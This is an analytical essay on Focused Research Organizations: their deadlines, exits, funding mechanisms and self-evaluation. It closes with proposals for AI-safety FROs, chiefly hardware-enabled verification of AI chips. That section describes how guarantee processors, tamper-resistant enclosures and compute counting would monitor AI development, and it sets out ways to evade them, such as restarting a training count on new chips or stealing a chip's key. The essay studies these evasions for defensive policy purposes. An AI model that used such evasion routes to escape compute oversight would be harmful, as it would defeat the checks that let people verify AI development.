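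The founders' inexperience seems to have caused more trouble than hiring did. According to Marblestone and colleagues, some founders found it hard to make important decisions quickly, release results before they felt perfect, or manage a growing, changing staff. Graduate schools rarely teach these skills, and an academic career can even teach the opposite habits. Scientists may suffer for years if they publish an error, but usually not if they spend another six months checking, which would take up a tenth of an FRO's usual term.

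Marblestone advises founding teams not to settle everyone's role too early, because the right division of work becomes clear only after people have worked together. Rodriques tells founders to avoid big egos, which he thinks are a particular risk for teams recruited from universities.

Convergent's staff also help to reorganize executive teams, though they don't report how often this has happened. An FRO's board can replace the chief executive and keep the engineers, the equipment and the project. This is an advantage over a university laboratory, which usually closes or moves when its professor leaves. But a new leader may want a different project, and the board then has to decide how much of the original plan to keep. Convergent faces its own change of leadership in December 2026, when Marblestone steps down as chief executive.

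### The dispute over end dates

Convergent Research justifies the fixed term mainly as protection against mission creep, an organization's tendency to keep adding goals. Enduring Planet's *Breaking scientific barriers with a Focused Research Organization*, an interview with Convergent's co-founder Anastasia Gamick, describes the form as a chance to try to solve a problem within a set period. A deadline gives the team a reason to drop attractive but unnecessary features. It also limits what a donor has to promise and lets someone leaving a secure job know roughly how long the new one will last.

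When a permanent institute finishes its first project, it still has a building and a payroll, so its managers look for another project. The new project may be good, but they will choose it partly because they have staff to employ. When an organization closes, its people and its donors' money can go to whatever scientific work looks most important at the time.

The objection to a fixed end date is that a tool can need maintenance long after its builders disband. Lean's developers fixed the kernel bug of July 2026 within an hour of the report, three years into the FRO's term. If someone had found a similar bug a year after the FRO closed, volunteers might well have fixed it, but nobody would have had the job of answering the report.

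Users can anticipate losing support when an FRO closes. A laboratory planning a five-year study in the FRO's fourth year would have to use the new tool mostly without support, so it might sensibly stay with an older method. If many laboratories make the same choice, the FRO will end with few users, which makes it harder to find anyone willing to take over the tool and so makes abandonment more likely.

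Employees can also plan for the end date. Convergent Research expects people who have worked at a successful FRO to be leading experts in their new field, with many opportunities in universities and industry. That should help recruitment, but the people with the best opportunities may take them before the FRO ends. If a third of a 20-person team left at the start of the fifth and final year, the FRO would lose only about 7 of its planned 100 person-years of work. The damage could be much greater, because those seven people may be the only ones who know how parts of the tool work, and they would be leaving just when the team should be teaching others to run it.

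How serious these problems are depends on what the FRO builds. A finished dataset, such as EvE's record of which drugs act on which proteins, mainly needs storage and someone to correct errors, so it would still be useful if EvE closed. Software like Lean needs developers for as long as people use it. A large instrument needs operators, spare parts and a site. Convergent Research announced in March 2026 that Dragonfly was building a telescope called MOTHRA. The telescope will be worth little unless someone pays to run it after the builders leave. According to Convergent Research, Meridial, one of the two FROs it launched in Britain, is responsible for developing and operating its microscope platform during its funded period. That platform will also need someone to pay for its operation afterward.

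The two sides are partly arguing about different things, since the arguments for a deadline concern the money and staff for building a tool and the arguments against it concern the tool's upkeep. A donor could set a firm end date for building the tool and still pay for its upkeep. Holding back 10 percent of a $35 million budget, or $3.5 million, would pay two maintainers $250,000 a year each for seven years. They couldn't add much to the tool, but they could fix bugs, answer questions and keep it working on new computers.

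The deadlines have not been firm. E11 Bio and Cultivarium, which Schmidt Futures announced in October 2021, have reached the five-year mark and still appear on public lists of FROs, and E11's cost forecast runs to 2029. There may be good reasons to continue both, since stopping E11 now could waste much of what it has spent. But a deadline creates urgency only if people expect it to hold, and later FROs will have noticed that the first two kept going.

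### Where the tools go

Convergent asks each FRO to plan its transition from the start. It labels the three possible exits .org (a foundation), .gov (a public service) and .com (a business). The labels mostly indicate who will pay afterwards.

A .org can keep a tool free for everyone, but it needs an endowment or steady donations. A .gov relies on public money, which can last a long time if an agency wants the tool. Rodriques has suggested planning some FROs as the first step in a government program. The FRO would make a kind of data cheap to collect, and a federal project would then collect it. A .com can raise far more money, but its investors have a reason to restrict access.

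Convergent promises that after a commercial exit, academics and nonprofits will keep free use of the FRO's intellectual property for research. This protects access to software and methods better than access to devices, because permission to use an invention doesn't help a laboratory that can't make or buy the hardware. The promise also covers only what the FRO developed. A company can improve the design and keep the improvements to itself, so the free version may be out of date after a few years.

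So far, the best-known tools still depend on the organizations that built them:

| Tool | Who maintains it now | Open to outside researchers? | End of five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forest 1 ultrasound system | Arbor Neuroscience, with a commercial partner | Planned | 2028 |
| Lean | The Lean FRO; Mathlib has its own contributors | Yes | July 2028 |
| PRISM brain-mapping method | E11 Bio | Yes, and Addgene supplies the DNA | 2026 |
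| Map of drugs' targets | EvE Bio | Yes, for those who accept its terms | 2028 |

### Forest Neurotech, Merge Labs and Arbor

Forest Neurotech has changed the most visibly. Convergent Research's *Forest Neurotech* describes the original aim as a device that could sense and alter activity across the whole brain. The device would also support "brain apps," so a new medical use would require new software but no new implant. Forest also planned to share its growing set of tools with neuroscientists and doctors, and repeated this commitment in a March 2024 press release on Business Wire.

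On January 15, 2026, Merge Labs announced $252 million in funding to develop ultrasound-based neural technology. Convergent Research listed OpenAI, Bain Capital and the video game executive Gabe Newell among the investors. According to OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs*, the company's co-founders include Sumner Norman and Tyson Aflalo, two of Forest's three founders. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, is also a co-founder, in a personal capacity. A month earlier, Marblestone had told FAS that the first major commercial spinouts of FRO technology were coming soon. Merge looks like one of them, although neither announcement specifies what technology, if any, it took from Forest.

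Merge started with $252 million, which is at least five times the usual budget of an FRO and well over half as much as Convergent has raised for all its FROs since 2021. Supporters of the model can reasonably argue that Forest used charitable money to develop a technology that was too uncertain for investors until they wanted to fund it. A skeptic could answer that if investors would put in that much less than three years after Forest began, they might have funded a smaller company in 2023, in which case Convergent's own rule implies that the project should have been a startup. Which view is right depends on what investors thought of ultrasound devices before Forest produced its first human images, and that can't be determined from the funding announcement.

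The nonprofit continued under the name Arbor Neuroscience. It is still an FRO in Convergent's family, but its goal is now to learn how to change brain circuits by design, so that doctors can predict which patients with depression, chronic pain and other disorders will benefit from brain stimulation. Its researchers plan to stimulate a circuit, measure the response, track the patient's symptoms and repeat this in the same person over months. The Forest 1 system, part of the equipment for these experiments, can image brain activity, and Arbor expects it to stimulate the brain soon.

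An FRO's goal is supposed to stay fixed, but Arbor's seems to have changed. The new subject is worthwhile, but it is further from the standard idea of an FRO than the original. Convergent warns founders against attacking their field's biggest problem directly, and Arbor introduces its subject as one of the hardest open problems in clinical neuroscience. Arbor is still building a platform, so the difference is one of emphasis. Leaving much of the device's engineering to a company may also be a good use of charitable money, once a company is willing to do it.

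Arbor Neuroscience now tests Forest 1 in its experiments and decides what the next version needs, while most of the development happens in collaboration with a commercial partner that Arbor doesn't name. Merge and Butterfly Network, which supplied Forest's early chip technology, are obvious candidates. Arbor still intends to let other researchers use its tools, and the engineer it wants to hire would write the documentation and make the equipment sturdy enough for them. Their access may depend on whether the partner is willing to supply devices to laboratories that compete with it.

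### New nonprofits, and Lean after 2028

Marblestone also told FAS that a small number of FROs had become new nonprofits, but he didn't name them. Convergent Research's April 2026 list still included all nine FROs from the 2025 table, so it isn't clear which ones he meant, who now maintains their tools, or whether the terms of access changed.

Lean's future matters to far more people. The Lean FRO began its five-year mission in July 2023, so it should finish in July 2028. Marblestone and colleagues describe Lean's path as the organic spread of an open-source tool as more mathematicians adopt it. This explains how Lean gains users, but not who will pay its developers. The code can stay open whatever happens, because anyone may copy and continue it, but the people who understand it best may have to find other work.

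Keeping five of the FRO's 22 staff as maintainers at $250,000 a year each would cost $1.25 million annually, a small sum for the companies that rely on Lean. Amazon and Harmonic have already given money to the FRO. But mathematicians might trust the proof checker less if one company paid for everything, so a foundation with several donors would be safer. The foundation would also need enough money to pay for more than repairs, since the FRO doesn't plan to begin its overdue work on memory efficiency until 2027, at most 18 months before its term ends.

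## Who chooses the projects and who pays

Every FRO needs a donor early on, because Convergent Research doesn't take an idea further until somebody offers to pay for it, and Lean will still need donors after 2028. Donors therefore have a large say in which tools get built. Since 2023, people who want more FROs have also tried a forecasting tournament, an open call in Britain and a federal competition in the United States.

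### Matching teams to donors

In 2023 Ken Griffin, a hedge fund founder, and Eric Schmidt, whose philanthropic venture had backed the first FROs, gave $50 million to fund more of them. That is enough for one or two organizations at the usual budgets. It is about an eighth of everything Convergent has raised since 2021, so the interests of a few rich donors can shape the whole portfolio.

The main advantage of private donors is that a project needs only one of them to agree to fund it. Suppose a radical proposal appeals to 30 percent of well-informed people. A committee of three that decides by majority would approve it about 22 percent of the time. If the same three people were donors who could each pay for it alone, at least one would fund it about 66 percent of the time. This is a good reason to agree with Marblestone, who told FAS that FROs shouldn't be "designed by committee."

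Showing a proposal to many donors also helps bad ideas. If a bad proposal has a 5 percent chance of winning over any given donor, and Convergent shows it to 30 of them, the chance that at least one likes it is 79 percent, so somebody else has to screen the proposals. Marblestone said that Convergent had put all its FROs through extensive peer review and learned from it, and that what matters is how the people in charge use the reviewers' comments.

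Rodriques described the search for donors as "somewhat ad hoc" matchmaking between goals, projects, teams and philanthropists. He thinks private money can be fast but government money can be more predictable. A scientist who spends months planning an FRO can't know whether a donor interested in the field will turn up. If none does, the research gap the FRO was meant to fill stays open, however important it is.

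Shortfalls are another problem. A team with $35 million for five years that spends $8.4 million a year instead of the planned $7 million will run out of money after four years and two months and need another $7 million to finish. If the original donor refuses, most of the first $35 million may be wasted, so the team has a strong argument for more money even if its work has been disappointing. New donors have less reason to help, since they would be paying for somebody else's plan.

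Marblestone and colleagues recommend raising most of the money at the start and finding several donors who share the project's aims. Having several donors makes a team less dependent on any one of them, but their priorities may differ, and the team then has to find milestones that satisfy them all. Marblestone and colleagues also urge teams to work out the smallest budget they can manage with, which seems risky because a team that cuts too far is more likely to need rescuing. Convergent is trying to build relationships with donors who would support its whole portfolio. With pooled funding of that kind, money left over from one project could cover another's overrun.

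### The FRO-casting tournament

In fall 2023, FAS and the forecasting platform Metaculus tried a more systematic way to compare proposals. Metaculus' *FRO-Casting* lists five life science proposals, all supplied by Convergent: a program to test research antibodies, a platform for monitoring molecules in the human body, a way to reduce antibiotic resistance in fish farms, a study of the genes of viruses that infect bacteria, and a map of how a worm's neurons respond to one another. Anyone could submit forecasts. FAS also recruited 20 specialists to review one proposal each and received 19 complete reviews.

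Wu (2024) explains in *Predicting Progress* that FAS hoped to reduce peer reviewers' bias against risky work. Because reviewers give most grant proposals scores near the top of the scale, a very low score pulls the average down more than a very high one can raise it, which hurts proposals that divide reviewers.

FAS worked with each proposal's authors to define two milestones, one they felt confident of reaching and one more ambitious. Reviewers assumed that each project would receive $50 million over five years. They estimated the probability of reaching each milestone, and its scientific and social impact if the team succeeded. The five proposals had 30 questions in total, three for each milestone.

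The impact scores ran from 1 to 10, and each additional point doubled the value. Wu calculated the value as 2 to the power of the score, so a 5 is worth 32 and an 8 is worth 256. She then averaged the scientific and social values.

Wu published the average forecasts but not the totals, which anyone can work out. For the second proposal, reviewers gave the first milestone an 88 percent chance, a scientific score of 6.41 and a social score of 3.72. Those scores are worth about 85 and 13, for an average of 49. They gave the second milestone a 36 percent chance and scores of 8.21 and 7.62, worth about 296 and 197, for an average of 246. The second milestone built on the first, so the project could end in three ways:

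| Outcome | Probability | Value | Probability × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither milestone | 12% | 0 | 0 |
| Only the first | 52% | 49 | 26 |
| Both | 36% | 246 | 89 |
| **Expected value** | | | **114** |

(The last column adds to 114 before rounding.) More than three quarters of the expected value comes from an outcome that reviewers thought unlikely. A reviewer who was asked only whether the project was likely to succeed might have rejected it.

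The same method gives the first proposal an expected value of about 200 and the third about 119. The second and third are nearly equal, even though the third had a much lower chance of reaching its first milestone, because reviewers thought reaching it would be worth more.

The proposals look much less favorable when compared with ordinary grants. FAS asked a small group of life scientists to score the average R01, the standard research grant of the National Institutes of Health. They gave it 5.2 for science and 3.1 for social impact, which works out to a value of about 23. The best of the three proposals is therefore worth roughly nine R01 grants. But an R01 costs $1–2 million, so $50 million would pay for 25 to 50 of them. Taken literally, the forecasts imply that ordinary grants would do three to six times as much good for the money.

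That reading is too literal, because the scale's verbal labels suggest much bigger differences than its numbers do. Reviewers saw an 8 described as "transformative," but an 8 is worth only about seven times the average R01's scientific score. An FRO certain to earn a 10 on both measures would be worth only 45 average grants. Reviewers probably chose the label that sounded right. If so, a funder can use the scores to rank FROs against one another, but not to decide between FROs and ordinary grants.

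Wu's final formula has an algebra error that a funder copying the method would need to correct. When two outcomes are independent, the formula leaves out the value of achieving both. For the fifth proposal, it gives about 34 instead of the correct 61.

A more basic problem is the pilot's assumption that neither universities nor companies would pursue FRO projects, which critics of FROs dispute. *Expected Utility Forecasting for Science Funding* (Wu and Dworkin, 2023) notes that a funder should subtract the value that other people would have produced anyway, but the pilot set this value at zero. Suppose that, without an FRO, other laboratories had a 50 percent chance of reaching the second proposal's first milestone and a 10 percent chance of reaching both. Their work would have an expected value of about 44, so the FRO would add only about 70, not 114. Asking reviewers for those two probabilities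 would have taken little time.

About two thirds of the reviewers liked the process or thought it worth pursuing, setting aside their complaints about the proposals themselves. They liked judging whether a project could work separately from whether it would matter, and not having to score the lead scientist's reputation. Some felt they were guessing, mainly because the proposals were only two to four pages long, with background material, and gave few details of methods. Wu accepts that this limits how useful the results are for the five proposals.

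The reviewers' best criticism was about milestones. One milestone promised to screen tens of thousands of viral genes and publish "promising new interactions," and a reviewer objected that a team could do this without achieving much. Vague wording makes a milestone easier to meet but less valuable, so reviewers didn't know whether to forecast a loose or a strict reading. Wu concluded that proposal authors shouldn't define their milestones alone, but she still wanted to leave the choice of methods open. The fish farm team, for example, could switch to a different strain of bacteria if the first proved too hard to reach.

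Wu called the approach promising and suggested that federal agencies add nonbinding forecasts to some review panels, then compare the projects each method would have chosen. This is a sensible next step, since the pilot had no comparison group and no money to award. The forecasts also assumed funding by 2025, so nobody can check their accuracy for proposals that weren't funded in time.

### The British open call

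The residency that Convergent Research ran with ARIA, the British research agency, had funding. *Announcing our new collaboration with ARIA as an Activation Partner* (2025) describes Convergent's plans to work with ARIA's program directors to find gaps in the fields the directors had already chosen, then recruit founders to fill them. Convergent hoped to launch at least one FRO.

The residency accepted about one in 20 of its nearly 100 applicants. Two of the five teams received funding and launched as focused research organizations, Meridial (£14 million) and Echo Labs (£7 million). The team working on hardware to help govern AI did not receive funding.

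An open call gives scientists a reason to write down ideas they would otherwise keep to themselves. It also reaches people Convergent's staff and donors have never met. The residency lets the organizers watch a team work for six months, which is probably a better test of a founder than a written proposal.

Unsuccessful applicants do much of the work in a funding competition. If 100 teams each spent four weeks of one person's time applying, they would together spend about eight years of work to produce two organizations. The four weeks are a guess. A short first application would reduce this waste. Applicants also had to fit ARIA's chosen fields, such as brain interfaces, programmable plants and mathematics for safe AI, and be in Britain or willing to move there. Researchers with excellent ideas outside those fields still had to look for a donor.

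The British government's Research Ventures Catalyst also chose an FRO, Bind Research, through its own competition and gave it initial support. Bind is only one organization, but it could become a useful comparison with Convergent's FROs because Convergent didn't select it.

### Federal money in the United States

In August 2025, Caleb Watney of the Institute for Progress proposed 25 X-Labs. Each would receive $10–50 million a year for seven years, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP), or $70–350 million in total. That is more than the $20–50 million a typical FRO receives over its lifetime. All 25 would cost between $1.75 billion and $8.75 billion.

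The proposal has separate awards for different kinds of organization:

| Award | What it would fund | Closest existing example |
|---|---|---|
| X01 | Open-ended institutes that pursue a broad problem | Arc Institute |
| X02 | Teams that build a defined tool, dataset or system | An FRO |
| X03 | Organizations that find, launch and oversee such teams | Convergent Research |

Both inventors of the FRO want agencies to pay for X03 organizations. Marblestone argues that new teams benefit from experienced governance and each other's advice. He may be right, but his own organization, Convergent, would be an obvious candidate for the money.

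The White House's 2025 AI Action Plan also recommended long-term agreements with FROs to speed up AI innovation and AI-enabled science, but it did not fund any FROs. That December, the NSF announced its Tech Labs pilot of up to $1 billion, and it expected to select teams in the first half of 2026.

NSF didn't meet that schedule. In May 2026, it relaunched the program as X-Labs, with up to $1.5 billion, and invited proposals for scientific instruments and quantum systems. In September, it added three topics: AI for physical systems, "From Sequence to Function" and "Computation at the Limit of Physics." As of November 23, NSF was still opening calls for proposals and had listed no awards.

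R&D World's *NSF's $1.5 billion X-Labs initiative promises flexibility but leaves key questions unanswered* describes three phases of funding. In Phase 0, due to begin in December 2026, teams get up to $1.5 million and nine months to plan. Those that NSF selects move to Phase 1, with $10–50 million a year for two to three years. Teams that pass another go/no-go decision can enter Phase 2 on the same terms. A lab that completes both later phases would receive $40–300 million, so $1.5 billion could support between five and about 37 such labs. On this schedule, no team can start its main work before about September 2027.

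Paying in phases fixes one problem with funding an FRO up front, because NSF can stop a failing project after two or three years and keep the rest of the money. A team that does well also knows where its next funding could come from. But its scientists may spend the months before each funding decision preparing for it, and good employees may leave if they doubt their lab will survive.

Federal money has so far been less predictable than Rodriques hoped. At the webinars that R&D World covered, officials answered many questions about intellectual property, milestones and eligibility by saying they would negotiate with each team. They had not yet written the criteria for entering Phase 1. Some flexibility is reasonable when nobody knows what a good lab will look like, but teams can't plan well without knowing the criteria. Phase 0 teams will also draft their own milestones, the arrangement Wu's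 reviewers warned about. NSF will evaluate the drafts, so its staff will need to know each field well enough to spot milestones that are too easy.

NSF also has a different goal for the labs, which it describes as "commercially viable platforms ready for private investment," and it chooses topics in which American competitiveness is a priority. Rodriques had advised federal agencies to support work that might be far from commercial use or entirely open, because the private sector already does the rest well. If investors will eventually pay for a platform, it is harder to argue that companies can't recover its value. Some X-Labs may still build public goods, especially scientific instruments, but the program could spend all its money and meet its goal without producing anything like Lean or EvE Bio's open dataset.

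### Convergent as judge of its own choices

Convergent helps choose the projects, raises their money, sits on their boards and publishes most of the accounts of what they have achieved. Four of its own staff wrote its 2025 field notes. A venture capital firm has similar conflicts of interest, but whether its companies eventually sell, and for how much, is evidence of their value that is hard to dispute. There is no such evidence for an FRO that gives its product away.

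Comparing Convergent's claims with the underlying evidence is one way to test the worry. Marblestone described a gain in samples per run in Parallel Squared Technology Institute's protein analysis as a gain in "cost-performance." The gain is real, but his description exaggerates it in Convergent's favor.

Convergent's field notes openly describe problems with rigid milestones, inexperienced founders and raising money midway, but only in general terms. Their table of nine FROs lists an achievement for each but no missed targets.

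The FRO-casting forecasts suggest how unusual that is. Across the five proposals, reviewers gave the confident milestones an average 73 percent chance of being reached and the ambitious ones 40 percent. If Convergent's twelve FROs had targets as hard as the ambitious ones, about five would reach them. This is only a rough guide, because the proposals were different and the forecasts may have been poor. Still, a portfolio of high-risk projects should contain some clear failures by the end, and readers should be able to identify them from Convergent's reports.

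Convergent could make its reports much easier to trust by having outsiders forecast, before launch, whether each new FRO will reach its milestones, and by publishing both the milestones and the forecasts. When the term ends, a different group could judge which milestones the team had reached and, if the team had changed its goals, whether the new ones were as ambitious as the old. The group could also count outside users and ask some of them what they would have used instead. One percent of a $35 million budget would provide $350,000 for this, enough to pay one evaluator $175,000 a year for two years.

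Donors are in the best position to insist on an honest evaluation, because they can make it a condition of their gifts, but those who have announced a bold project may prefer a flattering report. ARIA and NSF have less excuse not to require an honest one, because they answer to the public. NSF could also learn whether its funding made a difference, which is hard to tell from Convergent's small portfolio. If NSF scores its Phase 0 teams and keeps the scores, researchers could later compare the teams that barely qualified for Phase 1 with those that barely missed. The two groups should be similar in quality, so a large difference in what they went on to build would be good evidence that the funding mattered.

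## Proposals to use the model for alignment and interpretability

None of the twelve FROs that Convergent Research had launched by April 2026 has alignment as its stated purpose. Convergent Research classifies two of them, E11 Bio and CHI-FRO, under artificial intelligence, but both study the brain or the mind. Marblestone mentioned Oath, one of the newer names on public lists, in August 2026, but the name alone isn't enough to count it as an alignment project yet.

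Several people have nevertheless suggested using the model for AI safety. Their most detailed plan concerns computer chips.

### Hardware-enabled verification

Hardware-enabled verification means building features into chips or data centers that let an outsider check claims about how the hardware is used. A 2025 Institute for Progress essay by Nora Ammann and David Dalrymple proposes developing this through an FRO or a DARPA-style program. The project would build a prototype in the open, with public backing, then hand the design to the chip industry.

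Suppose a company claims that its new model passed a test of whether it would help someone make a biological weapon. To check this, an auditor needs access to the model, which may be the company's most valuable property. If the company runs the test itself, the auditor can't be sure that the company tested the model it sells, or that it didn't change the model afterwards.

Ammann and Dalrymple compare this with the used-car market before the odometer, when sellers knew how worn a car was but buyers had to guess. Once sellers could prove the mileage, buyers became more willing to pay. But dishonest sellers learned to wind odometers back, and much of the work on verification hardware would go into preventing similar tampering.

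Their design adds these parts to an AI chip:

| Part | What it does |
|---|---|
| Guarantee processor | Encrypts data, checks how the AI chip is used and signs statements about it |
| Interlock | Connects the guarantee processor to the AI chip's data path, so that it needn't trust the rest of the machine |
| Anti-tamper enclosure | Detects attempts to open or probe the chip, then wipes its secrets and disables it |
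| Secure update mechanism | Lets the developers fix security holes and change the rules after installation |

The signing uses ordinary cryptography. Each guarantee processor holds a private key, a secret number that should never leave the chip. The processor uses the key to sign a short statement, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that this chip signed that exact statement.

In a simple version of the weapons test, the guarantee processor would first compute a fingerprint of the model, a short number that changes if anyone alters any of the model's parameters. It would then monitor the test and sign a statement that the model with this fingerprint had passed. The auditor would receive the statement but not the parameters, which nobody can work out from the fingerprint. When a customer later used the model, the chip running it could sign another statement that the fingerprint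 matched.

The hardware could also check how much computation went into training a model. A treaty might require a license for any training run above 10^26 operations. A company with 10,000 chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second would reach that limit in about 116 days. The guarantee processors could count the operations, add up their counts and sign only a statement that the total was below the limit, so an inspector wouldn't learn what the company had trained. The company might try to cheat by training for 100 days, moving the partly trained model to a second set of chips and starting a new count. To prevent this, the count would have to move with the model.

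Some claims would be much harder to verify. Ammann and Dalrymple hope that a chip could eventually confirm that a developer had not trained a model on data relevant to biological weapons. The guarantee processor would have to check all the training data, and somebody would have to define "relevant" precisely enough for a machine to apply. Even a simple claim is only as useful as the test behind it, because a signature can show that a model passed a bad test, much as Lean can accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem.

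Software could do some of this without new hardware. A zero-knowledge proof is mathematical evidence that a computation gave a stated result, without revealing anything else about the computation. Ammann and Dalrymple want researchers to keep developing such proofs but call them "egregiously expensive" for AI, which involves vastly more data than the blockchain applications that have driven progress on these proofs. They also argue that software alone leaves cheap ways to tamper with the hardware it runs on.

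### How much tampering the chips must withstand

The enclosure may be the hardest part to get right, because the chips' owners could have the strongest reasons to open it. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024), an early outline of flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEGs), suggests surrounding the hardware with an active mesh that detects break-ins. The memo leaves the security of factories and shipping to others. That omission is serious if governments are to rely on the chips, because a country that could plant a flaw during manufacture wouldn't need to open the enclosure later.

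Supporters disagree about how secure the chips can be. The *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024) proposes them for international agreements and calls for a design that resists tampering even by states. In its *Request for Proposals on Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms (HEMs)*, Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors, says that a hostile state with little fear of being caught could probably defeat the hardware. Longview sees more promise in deterring "covert" adversaries, who will cheat only if they expect to get away with it.

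Even a mediocre enclosure might deter tampering. If an inspector has a 5 percent chance of noticing tampering on any one chip, and a secret training run needs 100 altered chips, the inspector has a better than 99 percent chance of catching at least one. This assumes that the chance of detection is independent for each chip. An attacker who found a flaw that worked on every chip and left no trace could alter all 100 without being caught.

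For this reason Longview also wanted to pay specialists to attack the devices, either as dedicated teams or in competitions. It was particularly interested in flaws that nobody can repair after a chip leaves the factory. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) lists protection against well-resourced attackers among the open challenges. A prototype that worked in the laboratory would not show that the device could withstand such attackers.

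### How far the hardware proposals have got

Ammann and Dalrymple estimate the cost at around $30 million over three years. At a typical FRO's budget of $350,000 per employee per year, this would support about 29 people, near the top of the usual range of staff sizes. The team would be smaller if its prototype chips cost more than ordinary laboratory equipment.

Their target is level 5 or 6 on the nine-level technology readiness scale, meaning a prototype that works in a realistic setting. The team would consult chip designers, manufacturers, cloud companies and AI developers throughout, then work more closely with them to finish the design and get companies to adopt it. The 2024 memo rated the readiness of its components using a color code that started at level 2, where a technology is little more than a worked-out concept. Taking a component from there to level 5 in three years would be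 ambitious, especially if other components depended on it.

The essay leaves open whether to use an FRO or a DARPA-style program. Competing DARPA teams could try different enclosures, which helps when it's unclear what will survive an attack, while an FRO could move faster. Ammann and Dalrymple are more clearly opposed to a disconnected set of academic grants, which they expect would produce slow, scattered work with little relevance to the newest chips.

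They also doubt that industry would act in time. They think none of the usual companies has the right combination of skills, resources and incentives, and that data centers built over the next few years will hold most of the future's AI hardware. But a three-year project that began in 2027 would finish its prototype in 2030, and industry would then need more time to put the design into production. If they are right about the data centers, the project could miss much of the hardware they most want to reach.

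Longview partly avoided this problem by favoring mechanisms usable within one to five years, through a software update or an addition to existing chips. Its call for proposals, now closed, listed "a focused research organization building FlexHEGs" as one of five kinds of work it wanted to fund, but it expected to award only $2–10 million across all five. The full $10 million would have covered a third of Ammann and Dalrymple's budget.

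The same call describes a much smaller project that could be useful sooner. A chip could show roughly where it is by answering messages from servers in known places. Signals travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond through optical fiber, so a chip whose reply arrives within 5 milliseconds, round trip, can't be more than 500 kilometers away. A cheater could delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but to make it seem nearer they would have to steal the chip's private key and have a closer computer answer in its place.

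Developers have built a first prototype of this system. Longview wanted a fuller version for leading Nvidia chips, accurate to within about 100–500 kilometers. It could help the United States enforce its limits on chip exports, but it wouldn't reveal whether a chip in a permitted country was training a dangerous model. A funder therefore has to choose between a narrow tool that might be ready soon and a general one that might take longer.

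The hardware-governance team in ARIA's residency came close to starting an organization in this area. Its failure to win funding is only weak evidence against the idea, because three of the five teams did not win funding. ARIA still has an interest in the subject. Its *Safeguarded AI* lists Ammann as a programme director and includes hardware guarantees in her work.

Atlas Computing's *Incubated Founder*, a job advertisement that one site posted under Convergent Research's name, offers specialists six months to two years to develop a project on securing AI. One suggested project would let a data center prove that it is running existing models or doing alignment research rather than training a new model. Founders must recruit a team, find prospective users and set milestones, then seek an initial grant of around $10 million. This is much like how Convergent prepares an FRO, but Atlas doesn't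 promise funding or require founders to use the FRO model.

### Interpretability

Nobody appears to have published an equally detailed plan for an interpretability FRO. The closest thing in Convergent Research's Gap Map is a single sentence about using AI to build tools that automatically explain and verify the behavior of other AI systems. It appears in the entry *AI Could Go Rogue*, in a list of eight capabilities that might make AI safer. The entry has no budget or milestones.

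Another of the eight, Convergent Research's *Secure and Privacy-Preserving Local AI Enclaves*, has a one-sentence description and one link. The link goes to an essay by Steven Byrnes, who writes about AI safety, responding to another writer's views on the subject. Convergent Research describes the Gap Map as a way to start conversations, so short entries are reasonable, but a donor couldn't use them to decide whether to fund an organization.

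Policy proposals for interpretability have mostly concerned the field as a whole. FAS's *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* recommends federal research funding, research agreements and a preference for interpretable systems when the government buys AI. It uses Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's comparison of interpretability to MRI. This comparison supports the case for an FRO, because few of the doctors who rely on MRI scanners could build them.

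An interpretability FRO could build and maintain software for inspecting large open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. In a typical experiment, a researcher records the numbers that pass between a model's layers as it processes text, and looks for a pattern associated with a concept such as deception. The researcher then strengthens or removes the pattern and checks whether the model's answers change.

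A student can run this kind of experiment with a small model on one chip. At two bytes per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters takes up 2 terabytes, so the parameters alone would fill 25 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. The researcher would have to record and change numbers on all 25 chips at once, and might have to rewrite much of the software for the next model. Many laboratories could use software that handled this for them, but a student who wrote it would publish few papers from it.

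An FRO could instead publish a shared dataset of model internals, so that other researchers wouldn't have to run the model themselves. Suppose a model has 80 layers, and each passes on 8,192 numbers for every token (a word or part of a word). At two bytes per number, recording them all takes about 1.3 megabytes per token. A billion tokens would need 1.3 petabytes, or about 650 two-terabyte drives. To save space, the team would have to record only certain layers and texts, which would limit the questions other researchers could study. Researchers who wanted to alter the model's internal patterns would still need to run it, so the dataset couldn't replace the software.

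### The argument from brain research

The Gap Map also recommends studying the neural basis of human social instincts, so that AI can "safely interpret and emulate human social behavior." Convergent Research gives no further argument for this. Byrnes, who contributed to the map, has written a long argument for it elsewhere, and Marblestone discussed a version of that argument on the Dwarkesh Podcast.

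The argument starts from the fact that most people come to care about others without learning a rule that they should. Genes presumably help by building brain circuits that make some experiences, such as a friend's approval, rewarding. But genes can't contain a description of the friend, whom the brain learns to recognize only after birth. The brain must therefore have some way to attach inborn rewards to concepts it learns later.

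AI developers have a similar problem. A model forms its own concepts during training, and developers might want it to care about one of them, such as human welfare, without knowing exactly how the model represents it. If neuroscientists discovered how the brain attaches rewards to learned concepts, developers might be able to copy the method.

A wiring map could help by showing how the circuits for inborn drives connect to the parts of the brain that learn. E11 Bio's method could supply such maps, and CHI-FRO's models could help test explanations of them. So this is the only approach to alignment for which relevant FROs already exist, although neither had to promise an alignment result to get started.

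The argument depends on several uncertain steps. A wiring map shows which cells connect but not what they do, so scientists would also need experiments on living animals. The first complete maps would probably be of mice, whose social lives differ greatly from ours. E11 forecasts that mapping a whole mouse brain could take until the end of 2029, and scientists would need more time to learn anything from the map. Even then, the brain's method might work only in an AI that learns much as a brain does.

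Success could also cause problems. Human social instincts include jealousy and a desire for revenge, so developers would have to know which instincts to leave out. Better knowledge of how the brain learns might help companies build more powerful AI before anyone knew how to make it safe. These are good reasons not to rely on brain mapping for alignment. It is still a fairly cheap bet, because neuroscientists want the maps whether or not they help with alignment.

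### Nonprofits that resemble FROs

Some alignment nonprofits share features of the FRO model without using its name. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, aims to take on research agendas too costly for universities and not yet ready for industry. The FRO's inventors wanted to fill nearly the same gap. But a research agenda can keep leading to new questions without producing a specified tool.

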